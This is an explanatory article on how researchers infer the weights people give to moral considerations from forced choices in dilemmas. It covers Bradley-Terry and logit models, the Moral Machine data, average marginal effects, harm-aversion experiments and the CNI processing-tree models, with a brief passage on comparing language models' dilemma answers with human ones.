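# Inferring the weights people give to moral considerations from their choices in dilemmas

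## How a moral choice becomes data for a model

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists often study moral judgement by giving people dilemmas with two options and fitting a statistical model to their choices. The model estimates how strongly each feature of the dilemma, such as the number of lives at stake or whether somebody was breaking the law, moved people towards one option or the other. Researchers read these estimates as a summary of how people trade off moral considerations, and some have used them to set priorities in algorithms that allocate scarce goods. How much researchers can conclude from the estimates depends on how the choices were turned into data.

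### What one choice shows

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that presented millions of visitors with dilemmas about driverless cars. In one example from the paper, the car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy.

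Suppose a visitor says that the car should stay on course. She may think that the young have a stronger claim to be saved than the old, that people who cross against the signal have accepted the risk, that a car owes protection to its passengers, or that it is worse to steer into a death than to let one happen. Any of these reasons would lead to the same click, so we can't tell from the click which of them she acted on. We can rule out some explanations. Each side has two males and one female, so she can't have decided by number or sex. She also can't be following a rule of always protecting pedestrians.

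A second dilemma changes only the signal, so that the same three people now cross on green. If she now wants the car to swerve, the signal made the difference, at least on that occasion. If she does not, the signal was not enough by itself to change her mind, though she may still have given it some weight. The method is to ask many such questions and work out which changes in the options go with changes in the answers.

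Each possible reason is a consideration, something a person may take to count morally for or against an option. For a model to use it, a researcher has to code it as a feature, a variable that represents the consideration in the data. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) code this same dilemma in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They describe the result of swerving as a list of counts of who survives, with a two for "old man" and a three for "red light". They then use a grid of ones and zeros to translate the characters into broader features, so the two old men and the old woman give the feature "old" a value of three. A female doctor would add one to "female" and one to "doctor". A visitor might also have wondered whether the passengers chose to ride in an untested car, but the coding has no feature for that consideration, so no analysis of the coded data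 will find it.

### A utility model, worked through

A weight is the number a fitted model attaches to a feature. A utility model uses the weights to score each option, usually by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. It then predicts that the option with the higher score is more likely to be chosen.

In a simpler case, a car can swerve and save three people, or stay on course and save one other person. If each life saved has a weight of 0.6, and swerving has a weight of −0.5 because people dislike intervening, then swerving scores 3 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.3 and staying scores 0.6, a difference of 0.7.

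A choice rule turns that difference into a probability. The usual one in this field is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of swerving − score of staying))

A difference of 0.7 gives 1 / (1 + 0.497), or about 0.67, so the model predicts that two answers in three will favour swerving. The formula is the logistic function. It returns exactly one half when the scores tie and creeps towards zero or one as they move apart. With the same two weights it gives these predictions:

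| Saved by swerving | Saved by staying | Score difference | Probability of swerving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Researchers observe only the choices, so they have to infer the 0.6 and the 0.5 by running the calculation backwards. If 668 out of 1,000 people swerve in the three-against-one case, the odds are 668 to 332, and the score difference is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.7. Several sets of weights fit this figure: 0.6 per life with a penalty of 0.5 for swerving, 0.35 per life with no penalty, or 1.0 per life with a penalty of 1.3. A dilemma with one life on each side shows which is right, because the lives cancel and only the penalty for swerving affects the score difference. If 378 out of 1,000 people swerve there, the logarithm of the odds is about −0.5, so the penalty is 0.5.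 The two extra lives in the three-against-one case must then contribute 1.2, or 0.6 each.

Logistic regression can infer the weights from many features and any number of answers. Each choice becomes a row of data containing the difference between the two options on each feature and the option the person chose. For any set of weights, the choice rule assigns a probability to the answer in each row. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the dataset, and the regression searches for the weights that maximize it. When there are more kinds of dilemma than weights, usually no set of weights reproduces all the observed proportions exactly. This is useful because a large misfit suggests that the model is wrong.

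A close fit can mislead, because a model with enough features can match accidents in the data it was fitted to. Researchers therefore set some choices aside and report held-out accuracy, the share of these unseen choices that the fitted model predicts correctly. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, fitted utility models to 80 per cent of about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car threatens one of two groups of pedestrians, then tested the models on the rest. A model that gave every character, human or animal, the same weight predicted 57.1 per cent of the held-out choices, not far above chance. Giving each type of character its own weight raised this to 73.2 per cent, and adding features for swerving and for crossing illegally raised it to 76.3 per cent. Kim and colleagues instead fitted their model to each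 respondent's first eight choices and predicted the remaining five, which is a harder test of whether the model has learned anything about that respondent.

These percentages should be compared with the highest accuracy a model could achieve, which can be below 100 per cent. In the three-against-one case above, a model with exactly the true weights would predict "swerve" every time and be right 67 per cent of the time.

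### Where the method comes from

The oldest idea behind these methods is that inconsistent answers carry information. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone noted that a person who compares the same two things repeatedly does not always give the same answer. He proposed that the impression each thing makes fluctuates around a typical value. The closer the two typical values are on the underlying scale, the more often the impressions change order, so the proportion of answers each way measures the distance between the values.

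Thurstone applied this to a moral question almost at once. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of nineteen offences in all 171 possible pairs and told them to underline the more serious one in each pair, guessing if they had to. Most later studies use this format, called forced pairwise comparison. He used the answers to place the offences on a single scale of seriousness, with vagrancy at the bottom, and checked the scale by predicting the proportions back from it. The scale predicted that 83 per cent of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did, but some predictions missed by eight or nine percentage points. At the top of the scale, rape ranked above homicide once Thurstone had taken the comparisons with all the other offences into account, although 56 per cent of students had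 called homicide the more serious when comparing the two directly. He thought the data there might be unreliable, but the result is an early example of a fitted scale that disagrees with the majority's direct answer.

Thurstone also identified a weakness that the method still has. His theory described one judge answering the same question hundreds of times, but his data came from hundreds of judges who each answered it once.

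The formula in use today has a different origin. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 paper on chess by Zermelo. Bradley and Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. In its original form, each item has a positive strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Taking logarithms of the strengths turns this into the logistic formula above. Thurstone's version uses the normal curve instead of the logistic, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar results once fitted.

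In 1959, Luce extended the ratio to any number of options. Under his rule, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the summed strengths of all the options. He derived the rule from an axiom about how choices from a large set relate to choices from a smaller one. The rule implies that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two. This is often implausible, but the problem does not arise in dilemmas with only two options.

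So far, each item has had its own score, so a scale of nineteen offences can't be used to score a twentieth. For moral dilemmas, the important step is to build the score from features. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* entry credits a version of this to Springall, who wrote the logarithm of an item's strength as a weighted sum of measured variables. Such a model can score an option that nobody has judged, as long as the researcher can code its features.

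Economists reached the same logistic form by studying how people commute. Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper of 1972, assumed that a traveller choosing between, say, car and bus picks the option with the greatest utility. Part of that utility depends on things an analyst can record, such as cost and travel time. If the unrecorded part follows the extreme-value distribution, which is bell-like, the choice probabilities take the logistic form. According to the background paper for McFadden's Nobel Prize (2000), psychologists in the line of Thurstone and Luce held that a person's choice is itself random, whereas McFadden assumed that each person knows exactly what they want and that the randomness represents what the analyst has failed to measure.

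The equations are the same on either reading, but the difference is serious for moral choices. A probability of 0.67 for swerving could describe a population in which everyone wavers, or one in which two thirds would always swerve and one third never would. If each person answers only once, we cannot tell from the data which is true.

In McFadden's best-known test, his team predicted before San Francisco's BART rail system opened that it would carry 6.3 per cent of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the observed figure in 1975 was 6.2. But McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would go on using buses. He added that researchers had since learned to forecast better by asking people what they would do in carefully constructed hypothetical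 choices.

In conjoint analysis, researchers ask people to choose between options that differ in several attributes at once. They set the values of those attributes at random so that they can separate the effect of each attribute from the rest.

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) brought the full method from travel research back to morals in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. They wanted to explain how a child could infer what the adults around it value from a few noisy examples of their behaviour. In their model, an agent's utility includes other people's welfare, weighted by their relationship to the agent. The model has separate weights for oneself, kin, members of one's group, anybody at all, people with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. Luce's rule converts utilities into choices. A learner who watches the choices then infers the weights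 by Bayes' rule, which revises an initial guess in proportion to how well each possible set of weights explains those choices. Because the weights belong to kinds of relationship and not to particular individuals, a learner who has seen somebody favour their kin can predict how that person will treat a new relative.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of twenty agents, using no human answers. The learner's estimates grew more accurate as it went from 500 observations to 2,000, but remained least reliable for the groups it rarely saw. The test shows that an observer can recover weights of this kind from sparse choices if the choosers have them, but not whether people do. The following year, Kim and colleagues applied the framework to human data from the Moral Machine.

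### The Moral Machine as a dataset

The Moral Machine is a website that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. It shows visitors a driverless car in an unavoidable accident and asks what the car should do. Visitors answer by clicking on one of two pictures, and they cannot choose "neither" or toss a coin. Awad and colleagues published results covering 39.61 million decisions made up to December 2017 by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

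A session consists of thirteen dilemmas about which of two groups should die. The site fills each group with one to five characters from twenty types, including a boy, an old woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Two dilemmas focus on each of six contrasts: sex, age, fitness, social status, humans against pets, and larger groups against smaller. The thirteenth is entirely random. The site also randomizes which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car or both are on the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Critics later disputed the selection of these nine attributes.

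This randomness separates the effects of age, the signal, the passengers' place in the car and the reluctance to swerve, which all favoured one answer in the elderly pedestrians' dilemma. Across millions of dilemmas, they do not always favour the same answer, since children also cross on red, old people also ride in the car, and the car's existing course sometimes threatens one group and sometimes the other. The design can generate about 26 million dilemmas, so hardly anybody sees the same one twice. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to compute the average marginal effect of each attribute, which is the average change in the probability of sparing characters when that attribute changes and the others vary as they do in the study. This effect differs from a weight in a utility model, although both are estimated from the same choices.

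The data have limits that a larger sample would not fix. Visitors selected themselves. Of the roughly 586,000 who supplied demographic information, 27 per cent were women, and most users were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. The dilemmas also leave out uncertainty, since visitors are told exactly who each character is, such as a doctor or a child, and who will die if the car goes a given way. Visitors could weigh all nine attributes or, as Awad and colleagues point out, apply a single rule such as always letting the car drive on, and a utility model will produce a full set of weights in either case.

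Thirteen answers are also too few to determine one person's weights on the eighteen features that Kim and colleagues use, so they chose a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the weights of individuals and their group together.

Treating weights inferred from such data as people's moral priorities requires several assumptions. The weights have to measure importance rather than the effects of how the researcher posed the questions. Considerations have to add up, so that a life or a broken law counts for the same amount whatever else is at stake. People have to hold such weights, and the weights have to be stable over time. The features on the researcher's list have to be the ones that people used. If a single rule is to serve many people, there also has to be a defensible way to combine their weights. As with McFadden's rail forecast, a model can predict well even when some of these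 assumptions are false.

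## What a fitted weight measures

Researchers use the word "weight" for four different quantities. A utility coefficient is the number that multiplies a feature in a utility model, such as the 0.6 for each life saved in the swerving example. A ratio of two coefficients is a rate of exchange, the amount of one feature that makes up for a given amount of another. An average marginal effect is a change in the probability of a choice, averaged over the cases in a study. A stated importance is a person's answer when asked how much a consideration matters. The four can give conflicting results for the same person even if none contains an error.

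### Coefficients and rates of exchange

A coefficient has no natural unit. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, state the general rule behind the Bradley-Terry model and its relatives: each option has a fixed score plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. Suppose one person has coefficients of 0.6 per life and −0.5 for swerving, and another has 1.2 and −1.0, with noise twice as large. The second person's totals are all double the first's, so the same option has the higher total for both. Both people swerve 67 per cent of the time in the three-against-one case, and we could not distinguish them by their choices however many more dilemmas they faced.

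Such coefficients are identified only up to scale, which means that the choices determine the ratios between the coefficients but not their size. Logistic regression sets the size by assuming a standard amount of noise and expressing every coefficient in that unit.

Doubling both coefficients doesn't change their ratio, since 0.5/0.6 and 1.0/1.2 are both about 0.83. For both people, avoiding a swerve is worth about 0.83 of a life. They would choose each option half the time if swerving could save 0.83 more lives than staying. This agrees with the earlier prediction that swerving is chosen slightly more than half the time, 52 per cent, when it saves one extra life.

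The problem of scale matters most when researchers compare groups. Suppose a model fitted to one country's answers gives weights of 0.6 and −0.5, and the same model fitted to another country's gives 0.3 and −0.25. The rate of exchange between the two considerations is the same in both countries, so the smaller weights don't show that people in the second country care half as much about saving lives. The second country's visitors may have clicked more hastily or read a worse translation, and either could shrink both weights by making the answers noisier.

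*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) avoids this difficulty in its analysis of the Moral Machine data. It fits 24 Bradley-Terry coefficients to the answers from each of 137 countries, then takes the higher-scoring option as that country's verdict on a new dilemma. Rescaling all of a country's coefficients can't change which option scores higher. But this method counts a country whose model predicts a 51 to 49 split the same as one whose model predicts 95 to 5.

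Rates of exchange depend on the units of the features. A coefficient of 0.05 per year of life gained is the same as 0.5 per decade, so we can't say whether years gained matter more than lawful conduct until we say how many years. Rates also become unreliable when the coefficient in the denominator is close to zero. If the estimate for a life were 0.05, give or take 0.05, then avoiding a swerve could be worth five lives or any larger number. Finally, a single rate for all cases makes sense only if the effects of the considerations add together, and it can mislead if a coefficient includes the effect of a consideration that nobody coded.

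### Average marginal effects

*Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced the average marginal effect to political science. The measure is attractive because it doesn't need a utility model. When the features are randomized, a feature's effect is the difference between how often people choose options with it and options without it.

Because the effect is an average over the other features as they vary in the study, it depends on the researcher's mix of cases. Take a person who follows the Bradley-Terry rule exactly and gives some feature a coefficient of 1. The effect of adding that feature to one option depends on how far ahead or behind the option already was:

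| Lead from the other features | Probability without the feature | Probability with it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 3 points |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 23 points |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 7 points |

For the same person, the feature's average marginal effect is 23 percentage points in a study where everything else is equal, but about 5 in a study where the other features put the option 3 ahead in half the cases and 3 behind in the other half. The effect is smaller in the second study because the other features nearly always decide the choice on their own.

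Noise makes this worse, because its effect also depends on the mix. Doubling this person's noise has the same effect on the choices as halving all the coefficients. In the first study, the average effect then falls from 23 points to 12. In the second, it rises from 5 to between 7 and 8, because the other features settle the choice less firmly when the person is less consistent. So a larger average effect does not necessarily mean that people care more.

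De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) made the mix of cases a separate topic of study in conjoint research. One remedy is to draw options that resemble the cases to which people will apply the results. This is feasible for elections, where we know roughly what candidates are like. It is hard to see how to do it for driverless cars, since Awad and colleagues themselves describe the frequency of real dilemmas as extremely hard to estimate.

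### The Moral Machine's figures

The best-known average marginal effects in this field are the nine that Awad and colleagues computed from the Moral Machine. The largest is for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more characters over fewer, then the young over the old, at 0.49. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, give rounded values for most of the others: about 0.6 for species, between 0.3 and 0.4 for sparing people who cross legally, 0.3 for higher social status, 0.2 for physical fitness, and 0.1 each for sparing women over men and pedestrians over passengers. The preference for letting the car stay on course is the weakest of the nine.

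The 0.49 is the probability of sparing the young characters minus the probability of sparing the old ones. When a dilemma sets young against old, the two probabilities add up to one, so they are about 0.75 and 0.25. This method gives larger numbers than the usual conjoint design, in which an option with the feature faces a random opponent that may have it too. It also gives larger numbers than the table above, where a coefficient of 1 produced 23 points. The same coefficient would produce 46 points (0.73 minus 0.27) if the two options always had opposite values of the feature. Moral Machine effects are therefore not directly comparable with those from conjoint studies that make a different comparison.

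The mix of cases also affects these figures. The effect for number is an average over dilemmas in which one group has one, two, three or four extra members, in almost equal proportions. If the website had shown only dilemmas with four extra members, the effect would probably have been larger, and might have exceeded the effect for species. The attributes were also not tested in quite the same way. Some dilemmas were designed to test age, whereas the signal, the car's course and whether a group is in the car vary only in the background of dilemmas about something else. Some of those dilemmas set people against pets, which probably makes the three background effects look smaller.

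For the same reason, dividing one effect by another does not give a rate of exchange, such as how many old people visitors would sacrifice for one child. To estimate that rate, a researcher has to fit a utility model to dilemmas in which visitors must choose between saving younger people and saving more people.

Awad and colleagues also looked for differences between people, using survey answers from 492,921 visitors. None of six characteristics (age, education, gender, income, politics and religion) changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1, and none divided people into groups with opposite preferences. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

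Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, converted each country's nine effects into standard scores, and grouped countries with similar scores. They found a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe; an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia; and a Southern cluster of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed in their preference for pedestrians or for people who cross legally.

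Careless clicking alone can't explain this pattern. It would tend to pull all nine effects towards zero, but the Southern cluster is above the others on some attributes and below them on species. Also, the closer a country's answers in the World Values Survey are to those of the United States, the more its visitors tended to answer like Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. This is decent evidence that the differences between countries are real, though it can't show how large they would be in representative samples.

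Standard scores record how far a country is from the average country, so readers can mistake a weaker preference for an opposite one. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, explain that the Moral Machine's public website has a similar problem. It rescales each effect so that the country with the weakest effect, out of 117, gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing the larger group and the United States 0.68, but respondents in Japan still preferred to spare it.

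Researchers now compare language models with people by putting thousands of Moral Machine dilemmas to a model, computing its average marginal effects, and measuring their distance from the human effects, with each set treated as a point in space. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations this way and found that a tenfold increase in size went with a distance about 21 per cent smaller. A single distance doesn't show which effects differ from the human ones, or whether they are too strong or reversed. Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models and found that versions of GPT-4 preferred humans over pets more strongly than people do, with effects above 0.9. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o reversed one human preference, favouring people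 of lower status, when told to answer as a progressive. No human subgroup reversed any of the nine preferences. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adjusted models' answers to resemble those of particular countries, using six of the attributes. For one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the distance fell by 10 per cent, but its effects still correlated negatively with the human ones, at −0.35. Dao-Sy and colleagues also point out that less extreme decisions tend to reduce the distance, so a model can move closer to people just by becoming less decided about everything.

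### Averages and majorities

The political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik showed that a positive average effect does not mean that most people prefer the feature, because the average combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength.

Suppose that 30 people in 100 always save a car's passengers. The other 70 save the pedestrians when the two groups are otherwise equal, and decide by the other features when they are not. Suppose also that the groups are otherwise equal in a quarter of the dilemmas, and that in the rest the other features favour the passengers as often as the pedestrians. The 70 then save the passengers in 37.5 per cent of dilemmas and the 30 save them in all, so the passengers are saved in 56.25 per cent of all answers and the pedestrians in 43.75 per cent. The average marginal effect is the difference, 12.5 points in favour of passengers, although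 70 of the 100 people would save the pedestrians if the groups were otherwise equal.

Defenders of the measure accept the mathematics but deny that it reveals a defect. They argue that candidates in an election differ in many ways at once, so the strength of a preference matters as much as its direction. For example, most voters are right-handed, and nearly all of them might prefer a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one. A large majority would then hold this preference, but it would have almost no influence on how anybody votes. The average marginal effect of being right-handed would be near zero, which is the right answer to the question of how many votes a candidate gains by it. Defenders add that a typical conjoint study can't estimate the share of people who prefer a feature, because each person answers too few questions.

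Which quantity we want depends on the use. A gain in vote share has an obvious meaning for a candidate who will face many voters and one opponent. There is no such total for a driverless car, because it would meet one case at a time. If the aim is to do what most people would choose in each case, we need a model that predicts the majority's answer to that case rather than the average effect. In the example above, such a model would have the car save the pedestrians whenever the groups are otherwise equal, while using the average effect would have it save the passengers.

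Averages can also hide disagreement, because opposing preferences cancel out. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes an immigration study in which an applicant's country of origin seemed to make little difference overall, although strongly ethnocentric respondents might favour some countries more than other respondents do. There is some sign of hidden groups in the Moral Machine too. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model that allows several rankings of the characters instead of one, and the human choices looked like a mixture of two or three rankings. A small average effect may therefore mean that hardly anybody cares about a feature, or that people care about it in opposite directions.

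### What people choose and what ought to count

All the quantities discussed so far are descriptive, in that they summarize or predict choices. The claim that a consideration ought to count for a certain amount is normative, and no improvement in a model's fit will establish it.

Visitors to the Moral Machine were more likely to spare a dog than a criminal, and they favoured executives over homeless people. A model that left out these preferences would predict the visitors' answers less well, so a researcher who wants to describe the visitors has to include them. But few people would take that as a reason to build the preferences into a self-driving car, and many of the visitors might object if they learned that status had swayed them.

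One reason to ask people how important each consideration is to them is that they can then disown an influence on their choices. After thirteen dilemmas, the Moral Machine showed visitors how much each of nine attributes had apparently mattered in their decisions. Those who took the survey could edit this summary to record how much they thought each had mattered. Awad and colleagues collected these corrections but did not analyse them. Stated importance may differ from fitted weights, and it is ambiguous in a way that coefficients are not. Someone who rates age as very important may mean that it often decided their answer, or that it should have. They may also be thinking of the difference between a baby and a ninety-year-old, while someone else is thinking of the difference between a forty-year-old and a sixty-year-old.

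Public preferences and official ethics conflict most directly over age. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues found that sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences in their data. They argue that people will not buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the road if they reject the rules the cars follow, so a government that refuses to favour children should expect a backlash after an accident and have its reasons ready. Their point is practical, and they do not conclude that the commission was wrong. Dao-Sy and colleagues take a similar view of language models that imitate a country's answers, under the heading "Alignment is not legitimacy".

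The practical argument gives policymakers a reason to know the figures, but not to copy them. To get from a fitted weight to a rule, they need a premise about why these people's choices should have authority over the decision. That premise also affects which quantity is relevant. If policymakers are worried about public acceptance, they need to predict how many people would object across a realistic mix of cases. If a hospital wants its patients' values to decide how many years of life gained should offset a longer wait, it needs a rate of exchange, which an average marginal effect does not provide.

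## Weights in laboratory studies of moral judgement

Each visitor to the Moral Machine answers thirteen questions about nine attributes, and none of the choices is carried out. In a laboratory, researchers can ask one person 150 questions about two considerations and then carry out one of the choices. This lets them estimate parameters for each individual, though for far fewer people and considerations. The parameters also differ in kind between studies. Some are rates of exchange, as in a utility model, while others are the probability that a particular consideration determined the answer.

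### The price of an electric shock

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014), Molly Crockett and colleagues measured how much money people will give up to reduce pain. Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes the procedure. The researchers divided 160 adults into 80 anonymous pairs, each with a "decider" and a "receiver", and matched electric shocks to each person's pain threshold. The decider sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. The shocks were for the decider in half of the choices and for the receiver in the other half, but the decider always got the money. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

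In its simplest form, their model gives the value of switching to the more painful option as

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money and Δs the number of extra shocks. The parameter κ (kappa) is harm aversion. Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for more money, and someone whose κ is close to 1 will give up a great deal to avoid a single shock. In the example, Δm is 5 and Δs is 3, so ΔV is 5 − 8κ, and anybody with a κ below 0.625 should lean towards the extra money.

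A logistic choice rule turns ΔV into a probability. Because the two weights add up to one, the model can include a separate parameter for how consistently the person chooses. Logistic regression would mix this consistency into the weights. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* estimated κ separately for self and other, and for gains and losses, and found that a model with a single consistency parameter for all four conditions fitted best. Differences in κ between conditions are therefore unlikely to be differences in how consistently people chose.

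The person is indifferent when each extra shock brings κ/(1 − κ) pounds. A κ of 0.5 therefore means £1 per shock, but the same person would have a κ of 0.99 if the researchers had recorded the money in pence. The price per shock is easier to interpret than κ because it doesn't depend on the unit of money.

On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the stranger. They wanted 30p for each additional shock to themselves and 50p for each additional shock to the stranger. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, a later drug study, accounts for the gap between the prices for avoiding and accepting shocks with a loss-aversion parameter, λ, which multiplies any loss of money and any increase in shocks. If λ is above 1, people want λ times the basic price to accept a shock but will pay only the basic price divided by λ to avoid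 one. The model correctly predicted 84 per cent of choices in one of that study's experiments and 85 per cent in the other. According to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, the best of several models that Crockett and colleagues compared had independent harm-aversion parameters for self and other.

Crockett and colleagues used real shocks because of evidence that hypothetical judgements do not accurately predict behaviour. *What we say and what we do*, which compares real and hypothetical versions of a similar task, suggests that the two may differ because a large gain tempts people more when they can actually have it. The preference for sparing others does not depend on real stakes, however. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants who only imagined the shocks still chose the less harmful option in 46 per cent of trials when the shocks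 were for a stranger, compared with 37 per cent when the shocks were for themselves. Real stakes matter more for measuring the price people put on a shock, since participants lose no money when they give up an imagined 40p.

Real stakes also limit what researchers can study. They cannot carry out a choice between one death and five, so experiments on killing use hypothetical cases.

### Consequences, norms and inaction

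In many laboratory studies of moral judgement, participants judge whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Psychologists have usually counted "yes" as a utilitarian answer, because it gives the better outcome, and "no" as a deontological one, because it respects a rule against killing. But a person may say no because they dislike intervening in general, or yes because killing does not trouble them much. Gawronski and colleagues designed the CNI model (2017) to separate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

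The model needs four versions of a dilemma. In two, a norm forbids the action, and in the other two a norm requires it. Under each norm, the benefits of acting exceed the costs in one version and fall short of them in the other. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of the model, describes its structure as a processing tree, in which each branch has a probability and leads to a response:

1. With probability C, the consequences settle the answer.
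2. If they do not, the norm settles it with probability N.
3. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise, whatever the dilemma.

*More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* estimated C at 0.120, N at 0.249 and I at 0.451 for its participants as a whole. On these figures, consequences settle 12 per cent of answers and norms settle 22 per cent (0.88 × 0.249). The other 66 per cent depend on the general preference, and a little over half of those, 36 per cent of all answers, are in favour of acting. The tree then gives these predictions:

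| Version | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Probability of acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm forbids action, benefits exceed costs | acting | not acting | 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48 |
| Norm forbids action, costs exceed benefits | not acting | not acting | 0.36 |
| Norm requires action, benefits exceed costs | acting | acting | 0.12 + 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.70 |
| Norm requires action, costs exceed benefits | not acting | acting | 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58 |

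Fitting the model reverses this calculation. Raising the benefits adds 12 points under either norm, which gives C. Changing the norm while the benefits are small adds 22 points, and dividing by 0.88 gives N. Because the model has three parameters for four proportions, it can be checked in one way, which is that raising the benefits must make the same difference under both norms. The Internet addiction data met this condition.

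That study concluded that participants were highly sensitive to both consequences and norms, but its evidence was only that C and N were reliably above zero. According to the fitted model, two thirds of the answers depended on neither consequences nor norms. C and N are also not weights in the utility-model sense. They don't include a number of lives, so we can't use them to work out how many lives would justify breaking a norm.

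The separation changes some conclusions. In traditional dilemmas, people with more psychopathic traits give more utilitarian answers. Studies using the CNI model tend to find that these people are less sensitive to both consequences (C) and norms (N), so their willingness to sacrifice someone may come from a weaker response to norms rather than a stronger concern for outcomes.

According to *To kill or not to kill*, a review of dilemma measures, the original set contained 24 dilemmas, and Körner and colleagues expanded it to 48 to make it more suitable for studying individuals. Each person still gives only twelve answers per version, so researchers use a hierarchical Bayesian form of the model. It converts each probability to an unbounded scale, treats a person's value as the group mean plus a personal deviation, and jointly estimates the means, the spread and the correlations between parameters.

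### Objections to the tree, and a third answer

In the CNI tree, a norm can affect the answer only if the consequences don't settle it. Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, propose instead that norms and consequences act at the same time and the stronger one determines the answer. In their tree, D is the probability that either one drives the answer, and N is the probability that the norm does, given that one of them does. The two trees make identical predictions, so people's answers to the four versions can't show which tree is right. But N differs between them. The estimates above, where N is 0.25, become a D of 0.34 and an N of 0.65 in Liu and Liao's tree, with the same four probabilities of acting.

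In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) discuss Baron and Goodwin's objection to the dilemmas. In the versions where a norm requires action, participants often had to stop somebody else, sometimes a colleague or a superior. They might hold back for fear of retaliation or of hurting that person's feelings, which has nothing to do with the norm under study. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer rewrote the dilemmas so that an assistant has set up the harmful action, assuming the participant wants it, and the participant can reverse it. Answers that went against both consequences and norms were then about half as common as in earlier studies when a norm forbade the action, but as common as before when a norm required it. The researchers traced the answers in the second case to a minority of participants who had apparently confused the two response options.

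A more basic objection is to the assumption that C and N are the same in all versions. Researchers make consequences and norms agree in some versions by reducing the benefit, for example from saving five lives to sparing people mild discomfort. There is little reason to expect consequences to determine answers equally often in both kinds of version. But estimating separate parameters would require more data than the four proportions that a choice between two answers supplies.

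Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer solved this in 2024 with the CNIS model, in which people can skip a dilemma when they can't decide. With three possible answers, each version gives two independent proportions, and the resulting eight are enough to estimate four values of C, two of N, the preference for inaction and a tendency to skip. The model with separate values fitted better. In the 2026 data, N was higher when participants had to overturn the assistant's plan than when they had to refrain from harm themselves, although the norm against killing was the same. The authors suggest that people may resent someone planning a killing in their name. If so, N measures the setting as well as the norm.

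In their new version, the CNIS Conflict model, a person may notice when consequences and norms disagree. If they resolve the conflict, they follow the consequences with probability C/(C + N), which has the same form as Luce's choice rule. If they don't, they skip. The older models have no state of conflict, so as theories of the mind they predict that people will feel no more torn when consequences and norms disagree than when they agree. In an experiment with 605 participants, the CNI model also failed to reproduce the average responses, even in the two-answer format for which Gawronski and colleagues designed it. That is a problem even if the model is treated as a measuring instrument that makes no claim about feelings. The Conflict model reproduced the averages in the three-answer format, though not all the variation between people.

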